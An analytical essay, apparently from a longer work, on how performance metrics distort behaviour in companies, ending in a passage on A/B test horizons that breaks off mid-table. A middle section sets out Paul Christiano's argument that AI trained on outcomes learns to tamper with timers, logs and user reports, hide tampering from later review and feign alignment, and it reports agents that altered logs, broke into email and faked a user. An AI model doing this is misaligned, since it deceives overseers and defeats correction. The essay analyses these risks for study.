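Some patterns in how companies pay people fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to research on electronics companies, which either employed their own salespeople or used independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each person sold. In fast-food chains, franchisees gave up at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the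 restaurant's future profits and so has a reason to look after it, which a manager with a large bonus for this month's sales might not have. These comparisons don't rule out other explanations, but they suggest that companies are often wary of paying for only the part of a job they can count.

The theory also suggests that one way to keep strong incentives is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. Larkfield could pay some engineers for speed and give others a fixed salary to maintain the code, which is similar to Barak's idea of giving each AI component its own objective. This works only if the tasks are separate. An engineer rushing to save milliseconds may write code that a colleague then has to spend a week cleaning up.

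A company can also hire people who care about what it measures badly. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) showed that the company can then tie pay strongly to what it measures well and rely on its managers' preferences to protect the rest. This could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals tie little of their chief executives' pay to those goals but hire chief executives who believe in them. An AI component would need to get such a preference from its training or instructions.

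### The angle between the measure and the goal

Load time leaves out part of the engineer's job, and a metric can also reward things that do no good at all. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how much they distort what people do and how much risk they impose on those people.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains distortion with a simple model. A worker can put effort into two actions, a₁ and a₂. Leaving out chance, her true contribution y and her measured performance p are

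y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The numbers f₁ and f₂ are how much each action adds to true value, and g₁ and g₂ are how much each adds to the measure. The company pays a bonus of b for each unit of p. If an action costs the worker half the square of the effort she puts in, she will choose a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Her choices therefore depend on the measure alone. The best bonus rate for the company is

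b* = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

Here f and g are arrows drawn from the two pairs of numbers, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. In the model, even with this bonus, the best possible, the company gets only a fraction cos² θ of the value it could have had by paying for true contribution directly.

Suppose that speed and maintainability matter equally at Larkfield, so f is (1, 1). Load time measures only speed, so g is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the best bonus delivers half the possible value. If Larkfield found a measure that also gave maintainability half as much weight as speed, the angle would fall to about 18 degrees and the best bonus would deliver 90 percent of the possible value, so an imperfect measure can still be very useful.

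But suppose the two actions are improving the code and removing product information. Both make the page load faster by the same amount, so g is (1, 1). The first helps customers and the second hurts them equally, so f is (1, −1). The arrows are at right angles, so cos θ is zero and the best bonus is zero. Paying for faster load times is useless here, even though load time is measured with perfect accuracy.

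In this version of the model, the two actions don't compete for the worker's time, so a bonus for load time alone doesn't encourage maintainability, but it doesn't reduce it either. If the actions do compete, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the losses can be larger.

Gibbons uses Baker's work to show that a measure can be highly correlated with the goal and still be a bad measure, contrary to a common assumption. A division's earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the economy. But paying managers for earnings won't necessarily make them do what raises the share price over many years, since they could raise earnings by cutting research. Larkfield's proxy metrics may likewise have tracked retention only while nobody was trying to raise them, so its analysts need to know what people will do once they try.

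Nobody at Larkfield knows f. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, assume that a worker's true contribution is too nuanced for an auditor or a court to verify. They suggest that managers use several formal measures and weight them by their own judgment instead of a formula. That can help, but it brings back some of the personal opinion that companies adopted metrics to avoid.

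### When people know what they are giving up

Everyone in these economic models knows what the company wants. The engineer neglects maintainability because she isn't rewarded for it, even though she knows why it matters. Economists call it gaming when people exploit a measure for their own benefit, and AI researchers call similar behaviour in AI systems reward hacking.

Gibbons repeats several cases. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, both of which cost the company money. At Sears, mechanics earned commission on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and they misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones.

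Senior executives do something similar, by their own account. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent would delay a new project to do so, even if the delay cost the company a little value. To make earnings smoother, 78 percent would give up some long-term value. Most of these would give up only a little, but about a quarter of all the executives would give up a moderate amount and 2 percent a large amount.

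These survey answers don't show how much value companies actually lose. The executives may also have thought they were serving shareholders, since investors can punish a company severely for missing a target. They cited their credibility with investors and their own reputations more often than their bonuses. If those were their real reasons, removing the bonus would not remove the pressure. The survey is strong evidence that executives can put a quarterly number ahead of a long-term goal even when they remember the goal and know they are harming it.

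### When people lose sight of the goal

People can also forget that a measure stands for something else, which accounting researchers call surrogation. A manager at Larkfield might begin with the strategy "make it easy to find food", adopt load time as one measure of it, and a year later sincerely describe the strategy as "make the page load in 800 milliseconds". She isn't cheating, and she would be surprised to learn that customers could no longer find what they wanted.

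Psychologists have a plausible explanation for why a metric replaces the goal. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. A team asked whether search is getting better may instead answer whether the page is getting faster, because it can read that off a screen.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested surrogation in laboratory experiments in which participants made decisions as managers of a company with a stated strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they varied how the company paid these managers. Managers paid on a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to act as though that measure were the strategy. Paying them on several measures reduced the effect, probably because it is harder to mistake several measures for the one strategy they are meant to represent.

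*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that participants who had helped select a strategy surrogated less than those who received it. This fits Gibbons and Kaplan's story about Mobil's American marketing and refining business. Its head said a competitor could take his company's scorecard and get nothing from it, because the benefit came from the many hours people had spent working it out.

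The experiments are good evidence about what causes surrogation, because the researchers set the conditions. They are much weaker evidence about how large the problem is in a real company. Managers there look at the same metric for years, which might make surrogation worse, but they also hear complaints from customers, which might correct it.

The results still matter for Barak's arrangement, because a metric that managers can easily read is also the easiest to mistake for the goal. His company would have some protection because its leaders choose the strategy themselves, but an engineer or a manager hired later would receive only the metric.

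The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture (*Value Capture*, 2024). People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers them a simpler version of those values, usually as a number, and the simpler version takes over their reasoning about what to do. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about steps, or go to university out of curiosity and end up caring about grades.

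Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents, whereas value capture changes what a person wants. A manager who surrogates should change her mind when told that the faster page is worse for customers. Telling this to an engineer who now cares most about the load-time chart may have little effect, because he knows that customers matter but no longer cares about them as much, and cutting his bonus may not help either.

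Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and he does not try to measure how often values change in this way. He also does not think that a simple score is always bad. People enjoy games partly because the scores are simple, but players can put the score aside when the game ends, which is much harder to do with a number that decides someone's career.

### Wells Fargo

The best-known metric at Wells Fargo, an American bank, was cross-selling, the number of the bank's products that each household held. Tracking it was sensible, because a customer who has a current account, a credit card and a mortgage with one bank is likely to be more profitable than someone with only one of these, and less likely to leave. The bank set its branch staff demanding sales targets, and its leaders wanted eight products per household. John Stumpf, then the chief executive, explained in the bank's 2010 annual report that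 they had chosen eight because it rhymed with "great".

Many employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published figures from the bank's analysis showing that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices, and it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the bureau and other authorities. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of possibly unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million.

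According to the bureau, the accounts in the first count had produced about $2.4 million in fees, a little over a dollar per account. The cross-selling metric counted each of these accounts as a product, although a customer who didn't know about an account was very unlikely to become more loyal because of it.

In 2020, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Department of Justice, people inside the bank called many of the practices "gaming", and senior managers in its retail business knew of the gaming as early as 2002. The bank still kept reporting its cross-selling figures to investors as evidence of success.

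The employees clearly knew that a fake account was not a satisfied customer. What the leaders believed is less clear. Some writers on surrogation cite Wells Fargo as an example, and leaders who saw the number rise every year may have believed that customer relationships were getting stronger. But the official account also describes managers who had been warned, and a manager who ignores warnings because the number looks good has done more than forget what it stands for.

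The bank also put severe pressure on staff, including the threat of losing their jobs, so the case can't show what the metric would have done alone. It does show that a measure with a good business reason can keep rising for years while people throughout the company know that many of the gains are false.

### The evidence that specific goals work

A large body of research suggests that setting targets helps companies, which is evidence against the claim that measures always drive out goals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, psychologists who studied goals at work for decades, found that people usually achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when asked to do their best. Their paper *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) reports average gains of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations from reviews of many experiments. At the lower figure, a typical person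 with a specific goal does better than about 66 percent of people without one.

In one of the best-known studies, reported by Latham and Baldes in 1975, logging truck drivers had been loading their trucks to about 60 percent of the legal weight limit. After the company gave them a specific goal of 94 percent, the loads rose to around 90 percent within a few months and stayed there. The company paid the drivers nothing extra.

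Incentive pay can work well too. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 percent when a company that installs car windscreens switched from hourly wages to paying for each windscreen installed. Gibbons accepts this result but points out that few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman argued that researchers and managers had oversold goal-setting. They compared it to a strong prescription drug, which needs careful dosing and attention to side effects. The side effects they listed included neglect of anything outside the goal, greater risk-taking, cheating and less learning. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto. Ford's executives set a goal of a car under 2,000 pounds and under $2,000, and the company rushed out a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

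They also had experimental evidence. Barry Staw and Richard Boettger had asked students to correct a paragraph that contained errors of grammar and content. Students told specifically to correct the grammar were less likely to fix the content than students told to do their best. In another experiment, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. Those who missed a specific goal overstated their results more often than people who simply tried to do their best, especially if they had only just missed it. This happened even when reaching the goal earned them no money.

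Locke and Latham replied in the same journal, under the title *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They objected that their critics relied on selected anecdotes and gave too little weight to a very large number of controlled studies. They argued that goals can fail when managers choose the wrong ones or set them badly, and they had written about such pitfalls themselves. For instance, they recommend that a goal on an unfamiliar, complex task specify what to learn instead of the result to achieve.

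Locke and Latham have the better evidence that a specific goal raises performance on whatever it specifies. Ordóñez and colleagues were right that a goal can make people neglect other things or lie about their results, and they supported this with experiments as well as stories. But a list of disasters cannot show how often goals do more harm than good, and Ford and Sears had much else going on besides a target.

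The two sides often measure different things. In most goal-setting experiments, researchers judge success by the same measure they gave people as a goal. That is a fair test if a logging company wants full trucks, and the legal limit also discourages drivers from overloading them. If the goal is only a proxy, this test cannot detect what people stopped doing to reach it. Staw and Boettger could detect it because they scored the content as well as the grammar.

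So Larkfield's engineers will probably get the page to 800 milliseconds if their manager asks them to, and they may not need a bonus. To find out what the engineers gave up to meet the target, Larkfield would have to look at work the target doesn't measure, for instance by asking an engineer from another team to change the search code and timing the change.

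## The case that capable AI will learn to satisfy the measurement

An engineer who neglects maintainability to meet a speed target has still made the page faster. Paul Christiano worries that a capable AI system given the same target might change the recorded speed rather than speed up the page. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI do what its developers intend.

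Christiano set out the worry in November 2022, in the comments under Barak and Edelman's essay. Barak and Edelman had mainly considered AI systems that people deliberately train to plan far ahead. Christiano described how a company that wanted only good code this week could still end up with an AI that has long-term goals.

### Reading the code or running it

Suppose an AI writes code for Larkfield. To train it, the company has to score its attempts, and training makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Christiano compared two ways of scoring. With process-based feedback, people read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and judge the work from that alone. With outcome-based feedback, the company runs the code, monitors how much computing power it uses and looks at what users say in the first hour after deployment. Barak's process for building features could supply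 both kinds, the first through its code review and the second through its A/B test.

Christiano thought that running the code would usually give better results. Running code is already a very useful way to judge an engineer, and it becomes more important as the engineer gets better and the people in charge understand less of the work. In an earlier interview he described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up everything the AI could do that they could not understand.

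A grocer that launched only code its managers could understand would therefore risk falling behind a rival that launched whatever tested well. Christiano did not know how large the rival's advantage would be, and he acknowledged that technical progress might reduce it. He feared that without such progress, competition would often push companies toward outcome-based feedback.

This feedback rewards anything that improves the recorded result. Suppose that, of 1,000 changes the AI tries during training, 20 make the page load 100 milliseconds sooner and 10 make the timer stop 300 milliseconds too early. If training rewards each change in proportion to the time it appears to save, the timer changes receive 60 percent of the total reward, although there are half as many of them.

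Christiano listed other actions that would score well, such as hiding evidence of faults, altering logs, faking or destroying user reports, and manipulating the users themselves. The insurance clerks Kerr described did something similar when they overpaid claims so that nobody would complain.

Larkfield could try to secure its timers, logs and surveys so well that only good code would score well. Christiano thought this might work, but it would mean a lasting contest between the company and the AI systems it depends on. He expected small cases of tampering and didn't think they would matter much. He was scared of tampering serious enough to make AI much less useful. He wrote that even this would in one sense be great news, because it would give researchers a concrete technical problem to work on.

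### How a correction can lengthen the horizon

If Larkfield discovers the timer trick three months later, after customers complain that search is slow, the obvious response is to label the trick as an example of what not to do and add it to the training data. The AI will soon stop using the trick, but it may have learned either not to tamper with the company's measurements, or only not to tamper with them in ways that people will later catch.

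| What the AI does | Score in the first hour | Review three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Never tampers | Reflects the real saving | Finds nothing |
| Tampers whenever the first hour's checks will miss it | Too high | Finds tampering, and training penalises it |
| Tampers only where nobody will ever find it | Sometimes too high | Finds nothing |

Training on the review removes the behaviour in the middle row but does not distinguish between the other two. The AI in the bottom row scores slightly better than the honest one.

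This also lengthens the AI's horizon, the span of time over which consequences affect what it does. At first only the first hour counted. To tamper only where nobody will find it, the AI has to consider, as it writes code today, what an engineer will see in the logs three months from now. It also gains a reason to influence what happens before then, for instance by having the logs deleted early. Larkfield gave the AI these three-month goals without meaning to, by training it on something the company learned after three months. If Larkfield later trains it on a trick that took a year to find, the horizon could stretch to a year.

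One commenter asked how an AI trained only on short tasks could understand long-term planning. Christiano replied that developers train language models only to predict the next word, yet the models have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. Even if the AI were no better than humans at long tasks, it could use its much greater skill at short ones to keep people from finding and correcting its mistakes.

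Christiano calls this a kind of overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training examples too closely and fails on what its developers wanted. Larkfield wants an AI that does nothing bad, but its training data can only record whether somebody eventually noticed something bad. The two standards agree on every example the company has labelled, so the AI can satisfy the second without satisfying the first.

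The usual test for overfitting is to try the model on new examples, but that would not help here if the same people label them in the same way. Larkfield would do better to set a trap, such as a log that only looks unmonitored. Christiano thought that well-organised researchers could probably find out by experiment whether models truly refrain from tampering. He was less sure that people would manage to do it, or to agree on the answer.

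He also gave an example in which 5 percent of AI systems have long-term goals and 95 percent have short-term ones. The 95 percent may keep tampering whenever it benefits them immediately. A company that gets rid of every system it catches will then select for the 5 percent with long-term goals.

That example contains no honest systems. Suppose instead that 90 versions of Larkfield's AI never tamper, nine tamper whenever they can get past the first hour, and one tampers only when nobody will find out. The later review removes the nine. The share of versions that tamper falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, although Larkfield can't detect the one that remains. How much harm the correction does therefore depends on how many systems would have been honest anyway, and Christiano's argument doesn't establish that number.

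Christiano's extreme case is a society that keeps training away every failure it can correct, until the only failures left are those it can't correct, for example because AI systems have permanently taken power from people. A grocer's coding assistant is far from that, but he asked readers to picture the same thing happening across the whole economy as AI takes on a very wide range of work.

### Engineers who only need to look good today

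Barak wanted AI components to check one another. Christiano agreed that developers would build many components that do this, each judged by its own short-term measure, but he thought they would have to design the arrangement as if no component could be trusted at all. A component credited for finding serious faults would exaggerate them if it could get away with it. Other components would then argue that its tests were misleading, and people would have to decide which was right.

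In his comparison with lay people overseeing Amazon's senior engineers, the engineers stand for these components. They care only about looking good today and don't mind if a decision looks terrible next year.

Real engineers usually do mind, because they want to keep their jobs and reputations. This is a large part of why people can rely on experts they don't understand. A patient can't judge how well a dentist has done a filling, but she can stop going to a dentist whose fillings fall out. This kind of trust takes years to build, and it doesn't help with an expert who doesn't care what the patient will think next month.

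Larkfield could reward its AI for how its code looks a month later, so that the AI takes next month into account. But this would give the AI the longer horizon that Barak and Edelman hoped to avoid, and a reason to conceal bad work for a month. If the company rewards only today's results, the AI has no reputation to protect. Dividing the job among more components doesn't remove this dilemma, because the company still has to decide when to judge each one.

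The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A company can run the same AI model a thousand times in an afternoon on problems whose answers are already known and watch what the model does, which it can't do with an engineer. The company can learn a lot about the model this way, as long as the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

By October 2026, Christiano expected that people would soon have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI, because large parts of AI development would become "extremely hard" for them to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

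### Would the company notice, and would it stop?

A commenter who disagreed with Christiano pointed out that tampering hurts the company that employs the AI. If the recorded load times are false, Larkfield loses customers. The AI would have to hide the damage almost perfectly to keep Larkfield's managers from ever finding out, which sounds very hard even for a superhuman system. Some of the damage would surface and alarm the managers.

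The commenter contrasted this with climate change, where the people who burn fossil fuels suffer almost none of the harm. Using a dishonest AI seemed more like employing a dishonest person or keeping careless accounts, and companies already spend a lot of money to avoid both.

Christiano agreed that dangerous tampering would almost certainly cost the company something, and he didn't think AI would be especially good at tampering until training made it so. But he thought a company that noticed the problem could easily choose the wrong remedy. Developers can often quickly remove a fault that is common enough to reduce profits by training the AI a little more on examples of it. The complaints then stop, the figures look right again, and Larkfield has no pressing business reason to ask which lesson the AI learned.

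Christiano saw a good chance that companies would use an easy technical solution if researchers found one. Otherwise he expected strong pressure to take the quick remedy, with people telling themselves that a competitor would do it anyway. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription may cure the patient but the surviving bacteria become harder to kill.

So the objection gives good reason to expect companies to respond to tampering, but less reason to expect their response to work. It is also weaker where customers or the public bear most of the harm.

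Barak proposed training the components separately to limit what any one of them could do, and the commenters argued over whether that was realistic. One asked why a single system should know about code, servers and the behaviour of users, since people learn these things in very different ways. Christiano answered by asking why a company would hire one person for a job that touches all three. Real tasks combine these areas, and large language models had already begun to combine knowledge of them.

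The commenter still expected separate modules to win, because each has a smaller problem to solve, and people can test it alone and monitor what it sends to the others. Companies have mostly not trained components separately. Even if they did, each component would still have its own score, and a coding module that knew nothing about users could still learn to stop the timer early.

Barak also questioned whether a company needs to keep training an AI on what happens after deployment. He imagined an AI that learns from outcomes during training and then works like a consultant with thousands of years of experience who does one project and learns nothing from it. Human engineers get bonuses for how their work turns out, but Barak doubted that it was a good idea to reward AI the same way. He wanted to keep the AI "disinterested" in the code it writes for actual use.

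This would stop Larkfield's own corrections from lengthening the AI's horizon while it is in use. Christiano replied that the AI would still behave as it had been trained to. If training had rewarded good outcome measures, the deployed AI would keep choosing actions that would have scored well. A sophisticated one might even tamper with a new sensor, though tampering had never earned it a reward, because it understood how the score worked. If it behaved very differently after deployment, its work would probably get worse, and the company would want to retrain it. If it started tampering, somebody would be tempted to penalise those examples and carry on.

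Barak's suggestion would then delay the problem more than prevent it. It works as long as nobody trains next year's model on this year's incidents, but developers have an obvious reason to train on them.

Barak and Christiano disagreed less about metrics themselves. Barak acknowledged that an AI can optimize so hard for the scores of a model trained to predict people's ratings that better scores go with worse ratings from actual people. He took this as another argument for concrete goals such as load time, which don't require a model of anybody's opinion. Such goals help when the risk is an inaccurate measure, but the AI Christiano described could also tamper with an accurate one.

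### An earlier version of the argument

Christiano had made a broader argument in March 2019, in the essay *What failure looks like*. Its first half, "You get what you measure", separates goals that people can easily measure over short periods from goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. But no one can use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

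Companies and governments already favour what they can measure, as Campbell's police departments did. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. For a while people would manage by improving their proxies and forbidding particular abuses, much as Larkfield adds a guardrail metric whenever something goes wrong. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would then use trial and error to find repairs too, again aiming at something easy to measure, "potentially over longer timescales". The 2022 argument explains in more detail how that could happen inside a single company.

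The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that "seem nice and straightforward", the best strategy for a system without those qualities is to appear to have them. Christiano adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would have warned them.

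He also gives a reason for hope. Training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to fake one. He writes that he doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear, and that none of his concerns are new. The essay carefully describes how things might go wrong but doesn't measure how likely that is.

In 2022 Christiano raised a possibility close to Kosoy's that doesn't require anyone to correct the AI late. An AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal may do its short tasks well so that further training doesn't change the goal, which is usually called deceptive alignment. Many long-term goals would lead to the same good behaviour, so a company couldn't detect the problem by checking whether the AI behaved well. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible. A commenter who also found it plausible thought that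 predictions about which goals training favours would probably be very wrong, because that depends on how developers build the system.

### Christiano's estimates in 2022 and 2026

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano "wildly" guessed a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He put the chance of deceptive alignment that resisted simple fixes at 25 percent, and the chance that AI would take over the world at 10 to 20 percent, depending on the exact definition.

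These numbers suggest that he expected people to cope with tampering more often than not, because even if tampering caused every takeover, at most half of the cases with a serious tampering problem would end in takeover. He told Barak that he could accept a 75 percent chance that AI checking AI would not be a problem, but that 99 percent would be hard to defend. Barak replied that he didn't like to assign probabilities to such events and wasn't sure 75 percent and 90 percent meant different things.

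Christiano's near-term estimate is now much higher. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. His three-year figure is about as large as the one he gave in 2022 with no time limit. He wrote that the numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a model.

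Two months later, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would have as little chance as someone trying to stop the US military.

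He said the chance of a takeover would be about even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for a much lower risk because he didn't expect them to go that fast. That estimate therefore doesn't replace the 15 percent, which already allowed for how people might respond. But he had become more worried over the autumn. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from 50 percent two months earlier, with low confidence.

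The lectures also described cases that resemble his list from 2022. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity altered logs to get a good score and ended up controlling the computers that ran the test. In another, which Field recounts, the UK AI Security Institute gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and encountered the project's maintainers. It hid evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and invented a user who argued that the code was reasonable, similar to the faked user reports that had been a hypothetical example in 2022.

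These cases are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes tamper with records and deceive people to complete a task. We can infer little from them about how often an AI asked to speed up a web page would do so, especially since attacking computers was close to the assigned work in the OpenAI test. They also don't show that either system had acquired a longer horizon.

Wiblin comes closer to that question in his introduction to the lectures, where he reports Christiano's view that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That would be the worse of the two lessons Larkfield's AI could learn from the timer trick. But a model doesn't need a long-term goal to hide its cheating from a grader who looks immediately. The model's horizon grows only if its training depends on what people discover later.

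Patel (2026), introducing the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for individual cheats to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping people in control of superintelligent AI.

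## Do short-run results predict long-run results?

Even if nobody tampers with Larkfield's measurements, a two-week test helps the company only if its result predicts what happens later. Companies can check this by running some tests for months and comparing the early results with the late ones.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026), by Leif Sigerson of Pinterest and 24 co-authors, collects what companies have learned from doing this. It draws on a one-day workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The organisers drafted a list of propositions from published evidence and personal experience, and the group spent eight hours discussing and refining it. The authors then backed each proposition with public evidence where they could.

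Much of this experience would otherwise have stayed inside companies. But outsiders can't check the private tests that participants had in mind. Some participants also wrote the published studies that the paper cites, so the experts' agreement and the studies are not independent of each other.

The paper's standard example is a company that changes how it ranks content. The company wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users in six months, but it has only seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits. A company that adjusts a chatbot may face the same problem.

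Long tests are rare compared with short ones. According to the workshop, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and a 2019 paper covering 13 organisations found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or longer.

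### Most effects keep their sign

Participants largely agreed that a change that helps during a normal test usually still helps later. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find a test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This strict definition of a reversal excludes gains that faded to nothing or turned into losses too small to detect.

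Netflix has published more detailed evidence. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise what members see. Many of these tests had tried several versions of a change, so there were 1,098 versions to compare with an unchanged service. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. They then classed both the prediction and the actual 63-day figure as a significant gain, a significant loss or neither. The two classifications matched about 95 percent of the time.

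This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the versions had no significant effect even after 63 days. An analyst who always answered "no effect" would have been right that often. The first 14 days are also part of the 63, which makes some agreement automatic. The 14-day predictions showed no significant effect for 86.5 percent of versions, 7.5 points more than the 63-day results. The two can therefore agree on at most 92.5 percent of versions, so the published figures can't all be exact.

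The 14-day prediction would have picked 65 of every 100 versions that deserved a launch according to the 63-day figure, along with about 17 others that did not have a significant gain at 63 days. None of these others had a significant loss in Netflix's data. A company that decides after two weeks would therefore err mostly by missing good ideas, and would seldom launch harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues think shorter tests are worth using even though they miss some good ideas. Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more experiments to make up for those ideas, and shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones, that their gains add up, and that running more tests costs almost nothing.

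The video platform ShareChat also compared proxies with its north star metric across past experiments. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) reports that three common proxies never moved significantly in the opposite direction from the north star in any experiment with a known outcome. The proxies were daily active users, the number of users who engaged with something, and time spent. This is good evidence for those three metrics at ShareChat, but it doesn't show how many others would have failed.

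### Many effects change size

An effect can keep its sign and still change greatly in size. When Pinterest tested badges, small markers that alert people to something new, the number of daily users soon rose by 7 percent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. The early result was right that badges brought people back, though it could have misled someone deciding whether the gain was worth the annoyance.

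Other effects grow over time. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain grew over more than four months. Workshop participants said that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. At that rate, if the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, only 28 percent of it will have appeared by the last day of a two-week test.

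The best evidence on how long an effect can take to develop comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment with almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, and to one advertisement per break, two, or alternately one and two. The group with the most advertising heard 84 percent more advertisements per hour than the group with the least.

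In the final month, each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1 percent. The effect grew for a year and settled after 12 to 15 months. A 1 percent increase in advertising seemed to reduce listening by about 0.02 percent at the start, but by 0.07 percent at the end. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

About four-fifths of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it, and the rest came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. This may explain the delay, since people can put up with irritating advertisements many times before they change a habit.

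An error this large does not always change a decision. If Pandora played 10 percent more advertisements and advertisers paid the same for each, advertising revenue would rise either way, by 9.8 percent according to the early figure and 9.2 percent according to the long-run figure. The error matters much more if the company's long-term goal depends on how many people still listen.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. The test length a company needs therefore depends on the metric, even for a single change.

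Effects that took time to appear changed decisions at Google. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people learn to ignore advertisements on the search page. Extra advertisements bring in more money at first because people still click at their old rate, but if the advertisements are poor, people gradually stop clicking on them.

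The effect of learning on clicks is difficult to measure because the number of clicks also depends directly on how many advertisements Google shows. The researchers treated two groups differently for months, then showed both the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

They also measured how users' behaviour changed as they got used to the new mix of advertisements. Each day they showed the new mix to a fresh random sample of users, for that day only, and compared them with users who had seen it throughout. Both groups saw the same mix that day, but only the second was used to it. The difference between the groups changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

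According to the abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term*, the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on determined whether they learned to ignore new ones. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They worked for Google and give no revenue figures, but the company probably would not have risked losing revenue by halving the advertisements unless it believed the finding.

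### What the reversals share

Google's experience resembles the exceptions the workshop identified. Participants thought reversals were more common when a company changes the quality or relevance of what people see, when a game takes as much money as it can from its players, and in some price tests. The blogger glinden (2012), who worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up ads there won their A/B tests and stayed up for months until the company could show they were reducing revenue.

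The workshop paper describes four reversals that involved quality or relevance:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | People spend less time on Facebook | After a year, they spend more time than the comparison group |
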